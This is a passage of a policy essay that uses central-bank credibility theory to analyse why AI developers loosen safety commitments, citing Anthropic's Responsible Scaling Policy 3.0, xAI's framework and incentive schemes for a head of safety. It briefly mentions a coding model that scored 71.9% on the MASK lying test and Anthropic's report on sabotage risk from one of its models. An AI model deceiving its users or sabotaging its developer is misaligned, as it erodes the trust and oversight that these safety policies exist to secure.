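A developer may also loosen a safety rule because it has learned that a model is less dangerous than it feared, that a test measures the wrong thing or that a required safeguard does not work. It would then loosen the rule even if it had no rival and nobody had relied on the rule.

Alternatively, the developer's preferences may have changed, whereas the policymaker's preferences in the monetary model stay the same. New executives may care less about safety than the people who made the promise, or shareholders may have gained influence. An authority that outlasts a change of leadership could hold a developer to its earlier aims, but someone would have to show that those aims were better.

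| Cause of loosening | Would it happen without rivals? | Could the developer have foreseen it? | Effect of binding one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | Yes | Yes | Others can trust its promise |
| Competition | No | Usually | It loses ground to rivals |
| New information | Yes | No | It may have to follow a mistaken rule |
| Changed preferences | Yes | Sometimes | Its earlier aims prevail |

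These causes can operate together. A rival's launch makes loosening more profitable, and people who stand to profit may too readily accept new evidence that the danger is small.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, formerly matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, is meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated it in May 2025 and left the higher levels largely undefined. It had committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

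Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic still promises to maintain ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals do, but several stricter measures, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from the stricter measures and could relax them if rivals had not adopted equivalents. It now starts from the weaker ones and will go further if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

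Anthropic also changed a threshold. Under the old policy, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic would have required a written case that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one, and the written case is now recommended rather than required. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Roadmap of safety goals and to produce a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally.

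Williams and Freund stress that no existing safeguard became weaker. Version 3.0 still loosens Anthropic's commitments, since the company may now proceed in circumstances where it had promised to stop.

### Which causes the record supports

Competition is the best-supported explanation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy presents this as a safety argument, stating that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

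Karnofsky says that slowing down might be a good idea if Anthropic could be assured that others would do the same. That assurance would make no difference in a pure case of time inconsistency, because the developer would want to loosen its safety policy even without rivals. Gallagher is far more critical of Anthropic but agrees that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Williams and Freund also accept that the collective problem is real. Their agreement matters because a company has an obvious interest in blaming its competitors.

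Karnofsky puts more weight on what Anthropic had learned. The old policy assumed that tests would show when a model became dangerous. But Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models arrived before such studies finished. This is a good reason to revise a policy built on clear thresholds.

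New information explains the change in security standards less well, because people inside and outside the company seem to have foreseen the problem. Karnofsky says he had always thought that companies could not protect a model from state-backed thieves if AI advanced very quickly, and had expected them to "figure something out". Habryka says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the standard was unrealistic and that the company would change it before having to meet it. In July 2024, Hermle and Leicht predicted that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. These predictions fit competition and time inconsistency equally well.

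The best evidence of time inconsistency is Karnofsky's description of how the old policy affected risk assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which would badly hurt the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities. He doesn't think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, the promise had been easy to make and became tempting to evade as the models approached the threshold, much as the theory predicts. Much of the temptation came from the fear of falling behind competitors, so even this evidence doesn't separate the effect of time inconsistency from that of competition.

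On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, but that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. The timing also suggests a connection, but Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite since February 2025, so Claude Opus 4.6 cannot have been the original reason. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, although it judged that the policy did not require one.

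A smaller change in May 2025 looks more like the two-step game. That month Anthropic activated ASL-3 and amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It called the revision minor. Karnofsky thinks that guarding against technical employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available, so Anthropic may just have been correcting an overambitious rule. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because Anthropic made the change just as the rule became burdensome.

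xAI, the developer of the Grok models, provides a starker example. As Gallagher reports, its August 2025 framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. New information or a change of heart is an unlikely explanation after one week. But so little time also makes it doubtful that anyone had yet relied on the promise, and xAI may never have meant the rule to constrain it.

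There is little evidence that preferences changed. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began arguing for the rewrite the following month. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagree about whether his view had changed since he wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. The primer called for delaying development "if needed" but also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the board. Habryka, who thinks Anthropic broke a promise, considers Karnofsky consistent and says other employees had described the policy as far more binding. The company may therefore have changed direction because a different view prevailed internally, without anyone changing their mind.

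Karnofsky would relieve the pressure on risk assessment by making less depend on the result. He argues that Anthropic can be more honest about a model's danger if finding it dangerous no longer forces a pause. Money and Banking's proposal for bank rescues has a similar logic, since it makes the promise easier to keep. But the threat of a pause also gave staff a reason to build safeguards in time. Karnofsky expects public goals and the embarrassment of missing them to provide much of the same motivation. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) offers a little evidence for this. It records that the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards about three months before the target date. However, Anthropic judged its own success. It had also expected to reach this goal, so meeting it is weak evidence of how the company would treat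 a goal that threatened a launch.

A safety authority could relieve the same pressure by assessing the risks itself, without changing what a developer must do in response to the findings. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund complain that the company is still effectively "grading its own homework". An independent assessor would not solve the competitive problem, since one developer could still have to stop after an honest finding of danger while its rivals continued.

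In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause nine months earlier, but on the day he published the essay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one by six weeks. Amodei called such delays costly and said that no particular safety problem had prompted the postponement.

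A developer that always preferred loosening would not have paused a release. Six weeks may be short enough to leave a company's lead intact, or caution may have become more profitable after a year of widely reported accidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. If investors consistently rewarded restraint, developers would be less tempted to loosen and would have less need for an authority to resist that temptation. One jump is weak evidence that investors do so, especially when the company had been publicly traded for eleven days and its value had already swung between $2 trillion and about $1.3 trillion.

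## Appointing someone more cautious than the principal

A government that expects to be tempted to allow inflation can hand the decision to someone who minds inflation more than it does. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain from this even though the appointee's priorities differ from its own. Economists call whoever delegates a decision the principal. A conservative delegate is someone the principal chooses because they give the feared harm more weight than the principal does. "Conservative" here does not refer to party politics.

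In the one-year inflation model, where nothing unexpected happens, the best delegate would care only about inflation. Such a delegate has a drawback only when the economy can suffer a shock.

### Adding a shock to the model

Suppose that after firms and workers have agreed wages, something like a jump in the price of oil changes output by ε (epsilon) per cent. The shock can be good or bad and is zero on average. Output is now

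y = π − πᵉ + ε.

The central banker sees the shock before choosing inflation. Society's loss is still ½[π² + λ(y − k)²], but the banker uses a personal weight on output, λ′, in place of λ. For any level of expected inflation, the banker's best choice is

π = λ′(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ′).

Because the shock averages zero, people expect inflation of λ′(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ′). Setting this equal to πᵉ gives πᵉ = λ′k, and putting that back into the banker's choice gives

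π = λ′k − λ′ε/(1 + λ′), and y = ε/(1 + λ′).

The term λ′k is the inflation bias. The other term in the inflation equation is the banker's response to the shock. When output falls, the banker allows extra inflation to recover part of the loss. A banker with a smaller λ′ produces less bias but also responds less to shocks.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and k = 2, as before, and a shock would cut output by 1% if the banker did not respond. A banker who shares society's weight on output allows inflation of 1.33%, and output falls by 0.67%. A banker with a λ′ of 0.08 allows inflation of 0.23%, and output falls by 0.93%. A banker who cares only about inflation keeps it at zero, and output falls by the full 1%.

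Averaged over all shocks, society's expected loss is

½[λ′²k² + (λ′² + λ)σ²/(1 + λ′)² + λk²],

where σ² is the variance of the shocks, a measure of how large they tend to be. The table sets it to 1.

| Who decides | Average inflation | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker who shares society's weight (λ′ = 0.5) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
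| Cautious banker (λ′ = 0.08) | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.23 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation (λ′ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Society, bound in advance to its best plan | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.17 |

Each total also includes the loss of 1.0 from missing the output target, which no banker can remove.

### Why the best delegate is cautious but not absolute

Rogoff proved that the ideal central banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation, greater than society's own. A banker who shares society's weight already responds to shocks as society would like, so making that banker slightly more cautious does almost no harm to the response and noticeably lowers average inflation. If a banker cares only about inflation, making them slightly less cautious lets average inflation rise a little above zero, which does almost no harm, and allows a small response to shocks, which brings real relief.

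The best λ′ depends on the size of the shocks. With a variance of 1, the absolute banker is nearly as good as the best one. With a variance of 6, the absolute banker would be no better than one who shared society's weight, and the best λ′ would rise to about 0.22. Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* gives the example of a country that needs to inflate away some of its debt to prepare for a war. A banker who refused could do great damage, which is why some later models let the government overrule the banker but penalize it for doing so.

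Bennett McCallum disputes that this trade-off is necessary. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he points out that average inflation and the response to shocks are separate, so a central bank can keep the average low and still respond fully. The last row of the table describes such a policy. The trade-off arises in Rogoff's model because a single number, λ′, determines both. A banker who gives output the same weight as society does, but has no wish to push it above its natural level, would also reach 1.17, as would a banker with a suitable contract penalising inflation. Extra caution is therefore a useful substitute when the principal cannot find or create someone free of the temptation to push output too high.

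The evidence on the trade-off is mixed. If countries suffer similar shocks and differ only in how cautious their central bankers are, those with steadier inflation should have less steady output. Debelle and Fischer found the reverse in industrialised countries between 1960 and 1992, though the result depended heavily on Greece. They suspected that some countries had smaller shocks and more capable policymakers. Germany's record was one reason for their doubts about too much independence. In the early 1980s, Germany lost output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point it took off inflation, compared with 1.8% in the United States. The Bundesbank's reputation should have made Germany's loss smaller.

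### What a cautious head of safety would gain and lose

A developer could apply Rogoff's idea by giving launch decisions to a head of safety, or a launch committee, chosen for caution. Rogoff's model concerns only money, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the developer has three models ready, each with benefits and harms scored in a way it would have accepted as fair when it wrote its safety framework. On launch day, waiting customers and a rival's plans make each release look 3 points more attractive to everyone in the company. This includes the head of safety, who nevertheless counts every harm twice.

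| Model | Benefit | Expected harm | Original plan | Chief executive on launch day | Cautious head of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 10 | 4 | Release | Release | Release |
| Merlin | 6 | 5 | Release | Release | Hold |
| Osprey | 5 | 7 | Hold | Release | Hold |
| Net benefit | | | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The head of safety stops Osprey, which the developer would have regretted releasing, but also stops Merlin, which was worth releasing. Someone who refused any model that could do harm would block all three and achieve nothing. The best result comes from a person who weighs harms as the developer originally did and isn't tempted to release on launch day. A developer should therefore first look for someone whose wealth and career don't depend on the launch, and rely on unusual caution only to offset any temptation that remains.

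A shock here is news that changes the value of a release. Suppose attackers begin exploiting a flaw in software that hospitals use, and Merlin is unusually good at repairing it. Merlin's benefit rises from 6 to 9, and a good decision-maker would release it quickly. The cautious head of safety in the example would now release it too, because 12 exceeds 10, but a head of safety who counted harms three times would still withhold it.

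Caution has a bigger downside here than in the monetary model. In that model, average output is the same under every banker because firms and workers adjust the wages they agree on. Users who never get Merlin miss out on its benefits, and no similar adjustment makes up for the loss. The developer recovers the loss only if people outside the launch decision behave differently because they trust the head of safety. For example, a legislature might choose lighter rules, or an engineer might accept a job. If nobody outside notices the appointment, the only benefit is the direct one of stopping models like Osprey.

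Delegation can also change what the principal does elsewhere. *Central Bank Credibility and Fiscal Responsibility* discusses Greece, where inflation fell sharply after averaging more than 10% for two decades. The Greek government then used historically low interest rates to borrow heavily. A developer with a trusted head of safety might similarly spend less on safeguards or start riskier projects, expecting the head of safety to catch the mistakes.

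Some problems that seem to call for a more cautious appointee may only call for a more patient one. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, bases his own case for independence on timing. Lower interest rates raise output and employment within two or three months but push up inflation only after a year or two, so an impatient policymaker eases too much. Launching an AI model follows a similar pattern when revenue starts at once but misuse takes months to appear. A patient head of safety could correct for this without exaggerating the harm, so they would have less reason than a more cautious one to block a model like Merlin.

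### How the principal could know what a candidate wants

Matthew Canzoneri objected to Rogoff's proposal, arguing that the public can never be sure of a central banker's preferences. Rogoff replied that certainty is unnecessary if the principal can tell which groups of candidates are more likely to be cautious. A candidate's career, past statements and friendships with other bankers are all clues.

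A developer could look for similar clues in candidates for head of safety, although some, such as worried speeches, are easy to fake. Having delayed a profitable product, or resigned over one, is better evidence because the candidate had to give something up. Outsiders need to see this evidence too, because much of the benefit depends on what they expect the head of safety to do.

Even a good record leaves it unclear why a candidate is cautious, a problem that the monetary model avoids. One candidate may weigh deaths very heavily, and another may think an accident is likely. Both could decide to hold Kestrel back today. If better tests then showed that Kestrel was safe, the second candidate should change their mind. If they stayed opposed, the developer would have mistaken dogmatism for caution.

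Rogoff also suggests that long terms of office could make central bankers care more about the future, and mentions Guido Tabellini's similar argument for overlapping terms. OpenAI's leadership appoints members of the company's Safety Advisory Group for only a year at a time, which gives them less reason to look far ahead. A committee depends less on one person's judgement, but Rogoff notes that group decisions may be harder to predict.

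The principal may not want a cautious delegate. The economist Thomas Palley asks why selfish politicians would appoint a conservative central banker, and argues that unselfish ones would not need to. He concludes that independence serves the interests of capital. But unselfish politicians may need one too, because even a well-meaning policymaker can be tempted to abandon its own plan, as Kydland and Prescott showed. Palley's suspicion about selfish principals is harder to dismiss for an AI developer, which may appoint a cautious person to reassure regulators while intending to overrule that person when it matters.

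### Whether delegation only moves the problem

Once firms and workers have agreed wages, the government wants more inflation than its conservative banker will deliver. If it can dismiss the banker at that point, people will expect it to, and the appointment achieves nothing. McCallum made this objection to contracts between governments and central banks. He argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that they "merely relocate" the reason for breaking the promise to keep inflation low, because the government is tempted to change the contract instead of the inflation rate.

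Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, developed the objection formally. Rotondi (2000), in a paper also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, sets out the steps. The government announces a penalty that the central banker will bear for each point of inflation. Firms and workers agree wages. The government can then soften the penalty before the banker acts, at a cost that rises with the square of the change. The number φ (phi) measures how much the government dislikes changing the terms. Leaving out shocks, inflation comes to

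π = λk/[1 + φ(1 + λ)²].

With λ = 0.5 and k = 2, inflation is 1% if φ, the cost of changing the terms, is zero. It is 0.31% if φ is 1 and 0.04% if φ is 10, and it reaches zero only if φ is infinite. A penalty of 1 per point of inflation would remove the bias if the government did not change it. When φ is 1, the government announces a penalty of 1.15 and then applies one of 0.69, as everyone expects.

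Jensen also found that these costs can make it harder for the government to keep a promise of zero inflation. Suppose the public trusts the government until it breaks its promise, and then expects the discretionary result for one year. Without a delegate, the government will keep inflation at zero if it gives next year's losses at least 67% of the weight of this year's. With a delegate and a φ of 1, it must give them at least 87%. The cost of changing the terms cuts the gain from cheating from 0.33 to 0.13, but it cuts the punishment by more, from 0.50 to 0.15, because the delegate keeps inflation fairly low even after the government has lost the public's trust. A developer could likewise overrule its head of safety once because it expects outsiders to trust the head of safety's later decisions anyway.

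Rotondi thinks Jensen leaves out the central banker's reputation. If the banker can build a reputation for low inflation whatever the government does, the costs of changing the terms need to be fairly high but not infinite. Driffill and Rotondi (2003), in *Delegation of monetary policy*, likewise argue that delegation lets more economies sustain zero inflation. *The Time Inconsistency of Delegation-Based Time Inconsistency Solutions in Monetary Policy* reaches Jensen's harsher conclusion in a dynamic model, finding that delegation solves the problem only if the government is infinitely averse to changing the contract.

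Only an infinite obstacle to reversing the appointment would remove the bias completely, but most principals don't need a perfect solution. In Jensen's one-year version, where φ measures the obstacle, a φ of 10 removes about 96% of the bias. The objection does show that the appointment is worth little without some obstacle to reversing it. A developer can also accept a larger obstacle to protect a person than to protect a text, because a person can still respond to evidence that nobody foresaw.

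### Which obstacles exist inside a company

Rogoff argues that an independent central bank is useful even if the legislature can later revoke its charter, as long as doing so takes a while. Surprise inflation helps only until people agree on new wages, so a slow legislature may act too late to benefit from it. In the United States, much of the delay comes from committee hearings and debates.

A company has little of this built-in delay. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee can already go ahead against the advisory group's recommendation. A developer could create a delay by requiring three months' notice before it removes or overrules its head of safety. This would stop it from doing either to beat a rival's launch next month, but it would do much less to protect an engineer who took a job years ago because of the developer's promises, or a legislature that has missed its chance to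 regulate.

Publicity is another possible obstacle. Rotondi describes work by Ali al-Nowaihi and Paul Levine, and by Berthold Herrendorf, on cases where outsiders cannot monitor policy well but can see the terms of the delegation. The government can then make a credible promise about the terms even if it couldn't make one about policy. Jensen objected that the benefit comes from the assumed transparency, not from delegation. The distinction may not matter much to a developer's critics. They can seldom judge whether Kestrel's safeguards are adequate, but they would probably notice if the head of safety lost the power to decide.

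Rotondi also cites a warning by Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff that a government could secretly compensate a central banker for allowing inflation. A developer can do something similar, for example by offering the head of safety shares, a promotion or a larger research budget, or by describing a dismissal as a resignation. Publishing the terms of the appointment would help only if the developer also had to publish later changes to pay and duties.

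The remaining obstacle to a reversal is the damage it would cause. If a developer dismisses a respected head of safety, staff who joined because of its reputation for responsibility may leave, and some customers may follow. This is probably the largest obstacle inside companies today, but also the least dependable, because employees who own shares may also want to launch.

Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, answer McCallum by arguing that political institutions such as the separation of powers can slow a change to the terms of delegation, reduce the gain from it or prevent it. They consider the European Central Bank a credible example. A company can copy this only if changing the head of safety's powers requires the agreement of someone with different interests.

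Rogoff explains why the difference in interests is essential. Surprise inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors, so some legislators have a reason to obstruct it. If the whole legislature wanted to reverse the central bank's decision, nobody would use the procedures that allow delay. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and board were unanimous in dropping the company's commitment to pause, which suggests that nobody with a vote wanted to delay the change. The people most exposed to a dangerous release are mostly outside the company and have no vote. A developer could give a veto to a body that gains nothing from a launch, but McCallum's objection would apply to that body too. Whoever can replace its members can still take the power back, though probably more slowly and with more people watching.

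## Paying or dismissing the head of safety by results

If a developer cannot find a head of safety who isn't tempted to launch, it could try to offset the temptation with a performance contract, which ties someone's pay, penalties or dismissal to a measured result. In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, Walsh (1995) worked out how a government could use such a contract with a central banker.

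### A penalty for each point of inflation

Suppose the banker gives output the same weight as society does, λ, but personally loses c for each percentage point of inflation. The banker then tries to minimise

½[π² + λ(y − k)²] + cπ.

As before, the banker sees the shock ε and raises inflation until a little more would do no good, which happens when

π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) + c = 0.

Because shocks average zero, people expect inflation of λk − c. If the government sets c equal to λk, they expect none, and the result is

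π = −λε/(1 + λ), and y = ε/(1 + λ).

The contract removes the inflation bias, and output moves as it would under a banker with society's weight and no contract. With λ = 0.5 and k = 2, the right penalty is 1 per point of inflation. If a shock would cut output by 1%, the banker allows inflation of 0.33% instead of 1.33%, and output falls by 0.67% with or without the contract. Society's expected loss is 1.17, the same as if it had bound itself in advance. Under the cautious banker, the expected loss is 1.23.

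The penalty works because it rises by the same amount with each point of inflation. This lowers average inflation without changing how much extra inflation the banker allows in a bad year. Walsh found that the result holds even if the central bank knows things about the economy that nobody else does.

But the penalty has to fit the person. The cautious banker with a weight of 0.08 needs a penalty of only 0.16, and a penalty of 1 would push average inflation down to −0.84%. Walsh (1995) stresses in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* that a contract based on inflation alone gives the best result only if the banker shares society's preferences. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini generalised the contract. In models more realistic than this one, the best penalty may have to change with the state of the economy, which makes it much harder to write down.

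Francisco Candel-Sánchez and Juan Cristóbal Campoy-Miñarro argued that a government that cares what it pays the banker would set the penalty at only two-thirds of Walsh's figure, which leaves a third of the inflation bias. The government in their model collects the penalties, so it tolerates some inflation. Chortareas and Miller (2006), in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!*, replied that a banker who is free to refuse the job will demand a higher salary to cover the expected penalties, so the government saves nothing by setting a lower penalty.

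Chortareas and Miller add that someone may accept a bad contract for the prestige of the post and then ignore its incentives. Many candidates for head of safety would probably want the job for reasons other than money, so a bonus may have little effect on them.

### A target that does the same work

Governments rarely fine central bankers, but many set them inflation targets. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that a target can imitate Walsh's contract. Suppose the banker dislikes missing a target of −λk, so that ½(π + λk)² replaces ½π² in the loss. Multiplying this out gives

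½π² + λkπ + ½λ²k².

The middle term is Walsh's penalty, and the last is a constant that doesn't affect any decision. In the example, a banker told to aim for −1% delivers zero inflation on average.

The banker therefore overshoots the target by 1 point in an average year, and the government has to tolerate this. Svensson accepts that inflation may exceed such targets on average, but considers them much easier to introduce than contracts. If a slump this year also lowers output next year, a constant target or a constant penalty removes only the average bias. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* finds that the contract does better than the target when the banker's preferences are uncertain, because inflation then varies more under a target.

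### New Zealand's governor

New Zealand came closest to writing such a contract into law. Its Reserve Bank Act of 1989 predates Walsh's theory. According to Te Ara's *Legislating for independence*, the act was part of a wider reform meant to make public bodies accountable. The Bundesbank had controlled inflation well but was not very accountable, and New Zealand wanted a central bank that was both independent and answerable for its results.

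Under the Act, the finance minister and the governor of the Reserve Bank signed a public Policy Targets Agreement. It defined price stability as inflation of 0–2% on the consumer price index and listed a few shocks, such as a natural disaster, that would excuse missing the target. The governor alone was responsible for meeting the target and chose how to meet it, but could lose the job for failing.

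Walsh (1995), in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, describes a dismissal rule, which removes the central bank's governor when inflation passes a critical level. In the best version, that level depends on supply shocks and on errors in measuring inflation. Walsh thought the Act had essentially this structure. A dismissal rule is cruder than a proportional penalty, though. If the limit is 2%, inflation of 2.1% brings the same punishment as 5%, and 1.9% brings none. A governor close to the limit therefore has a strong reason to dispute how inflation is measured.

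That argument arose in 1995. The Reserve Bank forecast that consumer prices would rise by more than 3%, but that its own measure of "underlying" inflation would peak at 1.9%. Walsh saw the change of measure as a sign that the Bank could avoid being held accountable under the Act. Inflation then rose above 2% even on the Bank's measure. The government kept the governor, Don Brash, and in December 1996 Brash and a new coalition government widened the target range to 0–3%.

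The overshoot was small, and dismissing a governor who had presided over a large fall in inflation would have been harsh. The wider range may also have been more sensible. But Walsh had warned that a government free to renegotiate the target would be tempted to set the limit too high, and the government did raise the limit soon after the governor missed it. The threat of dismissal can't have been very credible after that.

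The Act did not immediately convince the public either, since expected inflation fell only after actual inflation had fallen. However, Michael Hutchison found that the public's forecasts moved closer to the Bank's after the Act passed.

Ben Thirkell-White, a political scientist, notes that experts praised New Zealand's arrangements as a particularly pure form of inflation targeting. The arrangements followed Walsh's contract less closely, since the governor faced possible dismissal instead of a penalty that grew with inflation. *Transparent Monetary Policy*, a history of inflation targeting in New Zealand, describes the solution as hiring an inflation-averse central banker, which is closer to Rogoff's idea. In 2019 New Zealand moved interest-rate decisions from the governor to a committee and made employment a second goal, which a later government dropped in 2023. It is harder to dismiss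 one person for a group's decision, especially when the group has two goals.

### What the contract could measure

The three models from the earlier example show how a Walsh contract for a head of safety might work. On launch day, every release looks 3 points more attractive than it should. Suppose the head of safety feels this temptation and counts harms at their true weight, but loses 3 points of pay for each release. Kestrel and Merlin still go ahead, but Osprey does not. The net benefit is 7, the same as under the original plan and better than the 6 under the cautious head of safety.

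In the example, any charge between 1 and 4 leads to the same decisions, so the developer needs only a rough estimate of how strong the temptation will be. But if a rival's announcement doubled the temptation to 6, a charge of 3 would no longer stop Osprey.

Charging for releases has much the same effect as paying for stopped launches, and the scheme is easy to game. The head of safety could encourage teams to submit hopeless models and then reject them, or reject Kestrel on Monday and approve it on Friday. Product managers could combine two models into one release, or describe Kestrel as an update that needs no decision. The scheme would also look bad, because nobody could tell whether the head of safety had held a model back for the public's sake or for the money.

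**Pay tied to incidents** is closer to a penalty on inflation, because it depends on the harm itself. But the worst incidents are so rare that a careless head of safety could collect the bonus for years. Minor incidents are more common, but the head of safety may also run the system for reporting them, and discouraging reports is then the easiest way to improve the figures. A developer could reward prompt reporting instead, but the head of safety would then benefit from having more incidents to report.

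If pay depends on evaluation results, the head of safety will want Kestrel to score below the threshold for dangerous biology, and could make that more likely by giving the testers less time. If pay depends on how well the safeguards resist attack, the head of safety could improve the result by hiring mediocre attackers or tuning the safeguards to the attacks used in the test. The head of safety could also argue that the test doesn't apply, as xAI did when it said that its limit on lying did not cover a coding model. The Reserve Bank had a better rationale for preferring underlying inflation, but it was also choosing the measure by which it would be judged.

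**Audit findings** are probably the best of these, because an auditor can examine work that produces no score. The auditor could check whether testers had enough time and whether the report on Kestrel matched the raw results, and give the same mark whether the model was released or held. Someone other than the head of safety has to choose the auditor and the scope, because the head of safety could pick a lenient auditor or leave out the awkward projects. Paying for each problem fixed would produce a long list of trivial problems.

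The head of safety should not choose the measure used to judge their results either. Walsh shows that a central banker who could set the bank's objective would choose to ignore unemployment, however much the public cared about it. By the logic of Rogoff's model, a cautious banker gains by handing over to an even more cautious one.

### Jobs with several tasks

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why strong incentives can lead to worse work in a job with several tasks. If an employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, the employee neglects the others.

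Suppose a head of safety divides 40 hours a week between scheduled tests, which the company can count, and looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The value of each activity is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours on each add the most value. A head of safety who cares equally about both spends 20 hours on each, for a total value of 8.9. A bonus that doubles the personal reward for testing shifts the split to 32 hours of testing and 8 of searching, and the total falls to 8.5. Tripling the reward shifts it to 36 and 4, and the total falls to 8.0, even though the company is paying more.

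A bonus might still be worthwhile if it made a lazy employee work harder, but a head of safety who already works full-time has few hours to add. Walsh, citing Holmström and Milgrom, says the usual remedy when someone has several objectives is to combine weak financial incentives with some limits on the person's freedom. He thinks strong incentives suit a central bank in the long run, when inflation is the main thing it controls, and weak ones suit it in the short run, when it also affects jobs. A head of safety always has several objectives, as a central bank does in the short run. A mostly fixed salary, a small bonus based on an audit, and a list of tests that nobody may skip would fit the job better than a large reward for any single number.

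Microsoft's bonuses for senior executives are an example of a weak incentive. After a series of security breaches, the company made cybersecurity part of executive pay from its 2025 fiscal year. TechRadar's *Microsoft set to dock bosses' pay* reports that a third of the "individual performance" part of the bonus depends on a cybersecurity review by the board's compensation committee, with input from an independent third party. Quartz reported that financial targets typically determine 70% of chief executive Satya Nadella's annual cash incentive. If individual performance makes up the other 30%, security determines about a tenth of that incentive.

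For that first year, Nadella received a cash bonus of $9.56 million, according to GeekWire, with financial results at 117% of target and the operational assessment at about 152%. Together with the 70–30 split, those figures imply a target bonus of about $7.5 million, so security would be worth about $750,000 at target. That is a noticeable amount, but too small to outweigh the financial targets. The operational score doesn't show how Nadella did on security alone. A year earlier, his bonus was cut because he asked for a smaller one after the breaches, although the board considered the company's performance extremely strong, GeekWire reported at the time. An executive less willing to ask might have kept the money.

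Few companies tie executive pay to AI. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI in Incentive Plans* describes a review of about 2,500 annual shareholder filings from 2026. Only 58 companies included AI in executive incentives, and about seven of those used an explicit AI metric. Some of these incentives reward using or developing more AI. The Forum's *AI as a Performance Metric* reports that Cognizant set its executives a goal for developing generative AI, and that Ralph Lauren planned to replace citizenship and sustainability measures with AI ones.

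### Shares, delayed pay and dismissal

A small safety bonus will achieve little if the same person owns a lot of the company's shares. OpenAI advertised its Head of Preparedness job, which focuses on AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. If the person in that job came to own $10 million of shares, a launch that raised the share price by 5% would increase their value by $500,000, nearly a year's salary.

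Shares can encourage caution too, because a disaster would reduce their value. Requiring the head of safety to keep them for several years would strengthen this effect. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, and the harm to everyone else could be far greater, so even a patient shareholder would take too much risk.

Anthropic mostly pays its leaders in ways that give them a stake in growth. Dario Amodei's reported pay for 2025 was $17.96 million, including stock and option awards. His salary made up $654,167 of that (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). The "performance" condition on employees' stock units was that the company's stock-market registration took effect (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*). Outside directors will receive $325,000 a year in shares from 2027. They include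 Vas Narasimhan, who is on the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

The members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have very different terms, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) sets out. Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash. Their pay cannot depend on Anthropic's profits or on what the company does, and they may not buy or hold its shares. A developer could offer its head of safety similar terms, but the job would have to compete with others that come with shares. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages about $1.5 million per employee. The developer would therefore have to pay more cash than the trustees receive, which a company that can raise billions for computing can afford to do for one person.

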